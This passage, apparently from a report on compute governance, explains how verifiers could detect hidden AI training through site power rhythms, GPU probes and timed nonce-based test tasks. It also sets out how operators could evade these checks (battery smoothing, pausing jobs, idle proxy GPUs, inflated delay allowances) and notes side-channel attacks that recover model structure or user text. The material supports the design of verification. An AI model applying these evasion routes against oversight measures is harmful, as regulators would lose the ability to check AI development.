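A meter on each GPU gives the best signal, but Kimpson and colleagues doubt that governments would often agree to such close access. They studied whether a single meter on a data center's power supply could detect training. In a large training run, all the chips compute at the same time and then exchange their results, and their power draw drops by around 30 percent during the exchange. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the entire site's power draw rises and falls with it.

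The rhythm drifts as chips slow down or networks become congested, and a test that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses it. In their simulations, such a test detected 98 percent of training when the rhythm was steady but only 23 percent when it drifted moderately. They therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. It divides five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames and chooses one frequency for each frame to make the following score as high as possible:

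V = (1/N) × [Σ Lⱼ − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|]

Here N is the number of frames, and kⱼ is the index of the frequency band chosen in frame j. Lⱼ is the logarithm of how far the power in that band is above the frame's median. The second sum penalizes jumps between bands. Training produces a strong line that moves slowly, so it scores high. Inference produces peaks at scattered frequencies, and a path connecting them would incur a large penalty.

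When the operator made no attempt to hide, this method detected at least 96 percent of training, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent for each five-minute window. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, and each may average over half a second at most. Averaging over τ seconds reduces a rhythm of f cycles a second to a share

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

of its true size. With one cycle a second, a half-second average preserves 64 percent of the swing. A one-second average removes it completely, because every reading covers one full cycle. Detection fell from 94 to 32 percent when the average lengthened from half a second to one second. An ordinary utility meter that records a value every few minutes would be useless for this purpose.

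Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only strong variation in the work done in each step hid most of the five-minute windows, and the monitor still caught 87 percent of those runs within a day. The variation did not slow the chips down, but it made learning less efficient. With the version that hid best, a small language model (30 million parameters) needed 93 percent more computing to reach the same quality, or about 81 percent more after the researchers tuned the training settings. An operator might accept the extra computing for a short run. If the result holds at frontier scale, it would nearly double a very large bill.

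Kimpson and colleagues based their simulation of training on published measurements, but they had to build their own model of inference and have not compared it with a real site. The method also covers only training in which all chips run in sync.

Energy storage is a more practical way to hide training from the meter. A battery or similar device between the chips and the meter could charge during each pause and discharge during each burst, so that the site drew constant power. The operator would have to buy the equipment and accept wear and energy losses, but training would run at full speed. The operator would also have an innocent reason to install storage, because rapid swings in demand cause problems for the electricity grid. The verifier could put its meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the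 storage is inside the racks, the verifier has to meter the power there too, and loses the advantage of using a single meter.

Measuring how much computing a site does is harder still. In a separate study of covert computing, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that re-running the declared work on the verifier's own hardware would lower the limit on hidden work from 1.16 to about 0.34 times a machine's declared capacity, but only if the verifier knew the chips' clock speed. Otherwise the limit would stay close to 1, because the energy per operation changes with the clock speed and the accompanying voltage.

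A power meter can't measure clock speed, but an antenna beside the rack might be able to, since circuits give off radio waves at the frequency at which they switch. No such system is ready for use. The figures also come from the built-in energy counters of single A100 chips, and Kimpson and colleagues have not worked out an equivalent limit for a whole site.

### What the verifier has to assume

External sensors remove the need to trust the operator's software, but they depend on other conditions:

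| Assumption | How it could fail | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors can reach the hardware. | The operator refuses entry, or a chip has no separate power cable. | Access rights in the agreement, or a meter farther up the supply |
| Nobody tampers with the probe. | Someone moves it to another cable or runs a second wire through the coil. | Seals, cameras and unannounced visits |
| The reference contains only permitted work. | The operator trains while inspectors record it. | Witnessed recordings over several visits, and tests with known training |
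| The sensors cover every chip. | Training runs on chips that inspectors don't know about. | Chip registers, and comparison with the power supply of the whole site |

Physical access is probably the hardest of these to get. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would need to monitor the site continuously, and rival states may not allow this in their most advanced data centers. The probe's coil can close around the H200 NVL's power cable, but it misses the current that reaches the card through its slot. NVIDIA also sells the H200 as a module that takes its power directly from the board beneath it. The coil can't close around that connection, so a verifier would have to measure the server's power supply or build sensors into the board.

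Covering every chip in a cluster of 60,000 GPUs would also take 60,000 probes, unless one probe can monitor several GPUs at once, which neither probe study tested. A meter for the whole site avoids this expense, but a small training run could be hard to distinguish from the site's other loads.

Operators have their own reasons to object, because a rival government that attached fast sensors to their chips could learn about their models and users' text. Researchers have used the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable to work out the structure of the neural network running on it. Gargiulo and Kulp also cite attacks that recovered a model's weights from physical signals. Other attacks reconstructed users' text from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialized parts. The choice of parts depends on the text, so anyone who can detect the choices can use them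 to infer the text.

The verifier could reduce the risk by sampling more slowly, since Gargiulo and Kulp needed only a small fraction of their original rate. But they did not test how much slower sampling would hide, and it may still reveal a model's structure. Another option is a sealed device that analyzes the current on site and sends out only the verdict. The operator would then have to inspect the device to make sure it leaks nothing, and the verifier to make sure nobody has altered the monitor inside.

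## Timed test computations on chips that are not trusted

A verifier can give a chip some work and time the answer, even if the chip cannot produce signed readings and no inspectors are on site to use external probes. Monfared and colleagues developed this approach for verifiers that trust neither the host computer nor the GPU.

The verifier sends a task containing a nonce, so the operator can't prepare the answer in advance. A correct answer shows that some machine did the work, and the time taken suggests how much capacity that machine had free. If the GPU is also training a model, the task has to share the chip, so the answer should come late.

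The idea builds on older methods for checking software. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, had an NVIDIA A100 compute a checksum over the checking program itself, so that added or altered instructions would change the result or delay it. The verifier must run in a protected part of the same computer's CPU and needs the GPU's exact model and clock speed. The method also assumes that the operator has no faster GPU and no faster way to compute the checksum. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, lists similar conditions for timing-based checks in general, including a verifier no more than one network hop away. Monfared and colleagues allow the verifier to be much farther away, so they have to rely on much longer delays.

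### The four tasks

| Task | What it occupies | How the verifier checks the answer | What a delay suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash search | Arithmetic units and memory | Computes one hash | Other work is using either of them |
| Sequential delay function | Ordinary arithmetic units | Checks a short proof | Other work is using those units |
| Matrix multiplication | Tensor cores | Multiplies by random vectors | Other work, probably AI, is using the tensor cores |
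| Memory test | A large part of the GPU's memory | Compares a hash with the expected one | Someone has moved the test data out of that memory |

In a **hash search**, the GPU has to find an input x for which the hash of the nonce and x falls below a target. Hashes look random, so the GPU can only search by trial and error. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the search takes 1/p attempts on average. Monfared and colleagues use Argon2, a hash function designed to need a lot of memory. The drawback of a hash search is that solving times vary widely by chance. They follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so an idle chip that averages one minute will need more than two minutes for about 14 percent of tasks.

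**Sequential delay function.** The GPU starts with a number g and squares it T times, keeping only the remainder after division by N:

y = g^(2^T) mod N

Starting with g = 2 and squaring modulo N = 35 three times (T = 3) gives the sequence 2, 4, 16, 11. Each squaring needs the previous result, so more processors can't speed up a single sequence. Anyone who knows the prime factors of N can take a shortcut, so the operator must not know them.

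One chain would leave most of a GPU idle, so the GPU solves many at once. On a T4, an older NVIDIA data-center chip, solving 256 chains, each with about a million squarings, took 5.216 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.018 seconds. Because the time varies so little, small delays are much easier to notice than in the hash search.

**Matrix multiplication.** The verifier and the GPU derive two large matrices from the nonce, and the GPU multiplies them. It repeats this with new matrices until a hash of the product falls below a target. Monfared and colleagues chose matrix multiplication because tensor cores do over 90 percent of the arithmetic in large language models.

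The verifier can check that C = AB without repeating the multiplication, by picking a random vector r of zeros and ones and comparing A(Br) with Cr. For n × n matrices, computing C takes about 2n³ operations, while each comparison takes about 6n². With n = 32,768, the size used in the experiments, five comparisons need about 2,200 times fewer operations than the multiplication. A wrong product passes five comparisons with probability at most 1/32, and twenty comparisons would reduce that to less than one in a million. The verifier also has to allow for rounding errors in the GPU's arithmetic.

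A matrix of that size has more than a billion entries. At four bytes each, they would take about 3.4 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit connection, longer than the task itself took. The GPU would probably have to send a short hash of C by the deadline and C itself afterwards.

In a memory test, the verifier stores a large block of random data in the GPU's memory. At a random later time, it sends fresh nonces, and the GPU must compute hashes that read unpredictable parts of the block. If the operator has moved the block to the host's memory to make room for a model, the data must travel over the slower PCIe bus.

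### The decision rule

For the three computing tasks, the verifier chooses λ_min, the lowest acceptable number of rounds per second. It measures the time Tᵢ of each round, subtracts an allowance t₀ for network delay, and averages over the R rounds with valid answers:

T̄ = (1/R) × Σ max(Tᵢ − t₀, 0)

The GPU passes if T̄ is at most τ = 1/λ_min. Suppose that λ_min is 0.4 rounds per second, so τ is 2.5 seconds, and that t₀ is 0.025 seconds. The times below are invented but close to measured averages:

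| | Five measured times (seconds) | Average after subtracting t₀ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle GPU | 2.30, 2.27, 2.29, 2.31, 2.28 | 2.265 | Pass |
| GPU also running a small language model | 3.01, 3.04, 2.99, 3.05, 3.01 | 2.995 | Fail |

The published rule averages only the valid answers, so an operator could answer when the chip happens to be free, ignore every other task, and still get a good average. To prevent this, the verifier would need to count missing or wrong answers as failures, or at least limit how many it allows.

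Completion times for the hash search and the matrix task also depend on luck, so a few rounds are weak evidence. Monfared and colleagues therefore provide a second test, with a threshold based on the distribution of the total time. With 20 rounds and a 5 percent chance of wrongly failing a chip that just meets the required rate, λ_min, the average time per round may be up to 39 percent above 1/λ_min. If other work made such a chip take 33 percent longer, the chip would fail only about 38 percent of the time with 20 rounds, but about 88 percent of the time with 100.

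### Measured delays

Monfared and colleagues ran the tasks while the same GPU ran inference on various language models:

| Task and GPU | Competing model (memory used) | Average time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential delay, T4 | None | 5.134 s | – |
| | TinyLlama (2 GB) | 6.865 s | 34% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B (9 GB) | 9.250 s | 80% |
| | Llama 2 (12 GB) | 6.041 s | 18% |
| Matrix multiplication, H100 | None | 2.258 s | – |
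| | TinyLlama (2 GB) | 2.995 s | 33% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B (9 GB) | 3.802 s | 68% |
| | Qwen2.5-72B (48 GB) | 4.685 s | 107% |

In the hash search, which they ran on the T4, Qwen2.5-7B also caused a longer delay than TinyLlama.

The delays are large, but they don't always reflect the size of the competing job. Llama 2 used six times as much memory as TinyLlama but slowed the sequential task only about half as much. Monfared and colleagues explain that some models rely mainly on tensor cores and others on the ordinary arithmetic units that the sequential task needs. Training a large model relies heavily on tensor cores, so the matrix task would probably detect it better.

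The baseline for the matrix task is less settled, because another experiment with the same matrix size and difficulty setting gives an average of 1.321 seconds on an H100, not 2.258. The difference is as large as the slowdown from Qwen2.5-7B, and the paper doesn't explain it. The table lists GPU processing times measured by software on the machine under test. A verifier that doesn't trust the machine would have to use its own clock, and the measured time would then include network delay.

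In the memory test, a 60 GB block was stored on an H100 with 96 GB of memory. Answers came more than 350 milliseconds later when the block was in the host's memory instead of the chip's. Qwen2.5-72B needs 48 GB, so part of the block had to be moved off the chip to make room, and the answers were visibly late. Qwen2.5-7B needs only 9 GB and fit alongside the whole block. An operator could therefore run any job of up to about 36 GB on such a chip without failing the test.

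### Knowing how fast the chip should be

Two GPUs of the same model can run the same task at different speeds. *PRISM* (2025) reports differences of 1.64 to 14.04 percent between GPUs doing the same matrix multiplication in large training clusters. Repeated runs of various small tasks on a single GPU varied by 0.98 to 6.46 percent. A verifier with one threshold for all chips could easily miss hidden work that slowed a fast chip by 10 percent.

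Measuring each chip separately should help. *GEM* (2026) found that the same GPUs remained the fastest and slowest as the amount of work changed. But conditions that affect a chip's speed can still change after it is measured. On a water-cooled cluster of 384 H100s, *ClusterBench* (2026) found that matrix multiplication speed closely followed clock speed, which falls when the GPU's memory draws more of the available power. *Green500* (2026) traced signs of overheating on some H100 servers to defective thermal pads, which carry heat away from the chip. A chip with such a fault might finish a test late even if it did no hidden work.

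An operator could also cheat while the verifier measures the chip's normal speed, by running other work or lowering the GPU's power limit. The verifier would then set the threshold too high, and hidden work could later go undetected. Lower power limits are common because they can save energy with little loss of performance, so a low limit wouldn't prove bad intent.

### Using another machine or pausing the hidden work

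A correct answer doesn't show which GPU produced it. Monfared and colleagues make it hard to compute the answer on other kinds of hardware, partly by choosing tasks that suit GPUs. They also suggest a fingerprint based on small rounding differences between GPU models, but it can't distinguish two GPUs of the same model, and they accept that an identical GPU could produce the answer instead.

This gap is serious for a regulator because a large operator may own thousands of identical GPUs and could keep a few idle to run the tests for the rest. If each GPU received a two-second task once a minute at staggered times, one idle GPU could do the tasks for up to 30 others. Testing all the GPUs at the same moment would prevent this. The memory test is harder to cheat this way because a 96 GB chip can hold only one 60 GB block.

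The operator can also pause the hidden job when a task arrives and resume it afterwards. Suppose a new round starts every 10 seconds and the task takes 2.3 seconds on an idle chip. If switching between jobs took no time, the operator could answer every round on time and still train for 77 percent of the day. To prevent this, the verifier has to leave almost no time between rounds, which also leaves almost no time for permitted work.

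Random timing makes pausing harder in the memory test, because the operator would have to bring the block back before answering. Monfared and colleagues wait a random time between 0 and 120 seconds before each test, with every value equally likely. An operator who moves the block out for the first 30 seconds after each test has a 25 percent chance of being tested during that time. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one late answer is 94 percent.

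They see no practical advantage in an exponential distribution of waiting times, in which the chance of a test is the same at every moment. With the same average wait, however, it would raise the risk in those first 30 seconds to 39 percent. The difference would matter if a verifier needed several late answers to justify an inspection.

### Network delay

Ordinary network delay is a fairly small problem for these tests. In one memory experiment, the network added about 25 milliseconds, far less than the gap of more than 350 milliseconds. A more distant verifier could use longer tasks so that the same variation in network delay matters less.

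The allowance t₀ is riskier because the operator may be able to influence it. Suppose the true delay is 25 milliseconds, but the operator holds back messages while the verifier measures it, so that it appears to be 400. The verifier then subtracts 375 milliseconds too much from every round, which could hide a 350-millisecond gap in the memory test if the verifier applied the same correction there. The verifier could limit the problem by measuring the delay with its own equipment near the site, or by setting a maximum allowance based on distance.

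### Comparison with passive telemetry

Timed tasks measure spare capacity, so a late answer doesn't show that a chip is training a model. All the competing AI work in these experiments was inference, and it delayed the answers considerably. Monfared and colleagues call their measurements "heuristic indicators of usage" and report no detection or false-positive rates. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is more useful because it classifies the kind of work a chip is doing, but it needs genuine readings.

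Passive telemetry also uses far fewer computing resources. Collecting the nine NVML signals causes no measurable slowdown, but all three computing tasks increased power use, took up GPU memory and noticeably slowed inference in ten-minute trials. If 60,000 otherwise idle H100s ran such tasks continuously at close to their 700-watt limit, they would use about 42 megawatts. The memory test added little power and barely slowed inference, but it permanently took up 60 of the GPU's 96 GB of memory, which few operators of large models could spare.

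The method is therefore most useful for chips that are supposed to be idle, for example under an agreement to suspend work at a site. If an operator there replayed telemetry from an idle chip while training a model, consistently late answers would contradict the telemetry. At a site that is allowed to run inference, an operator could replay telemetry from a busy inference server while training a model, and the verifier would expect late answers anyway.
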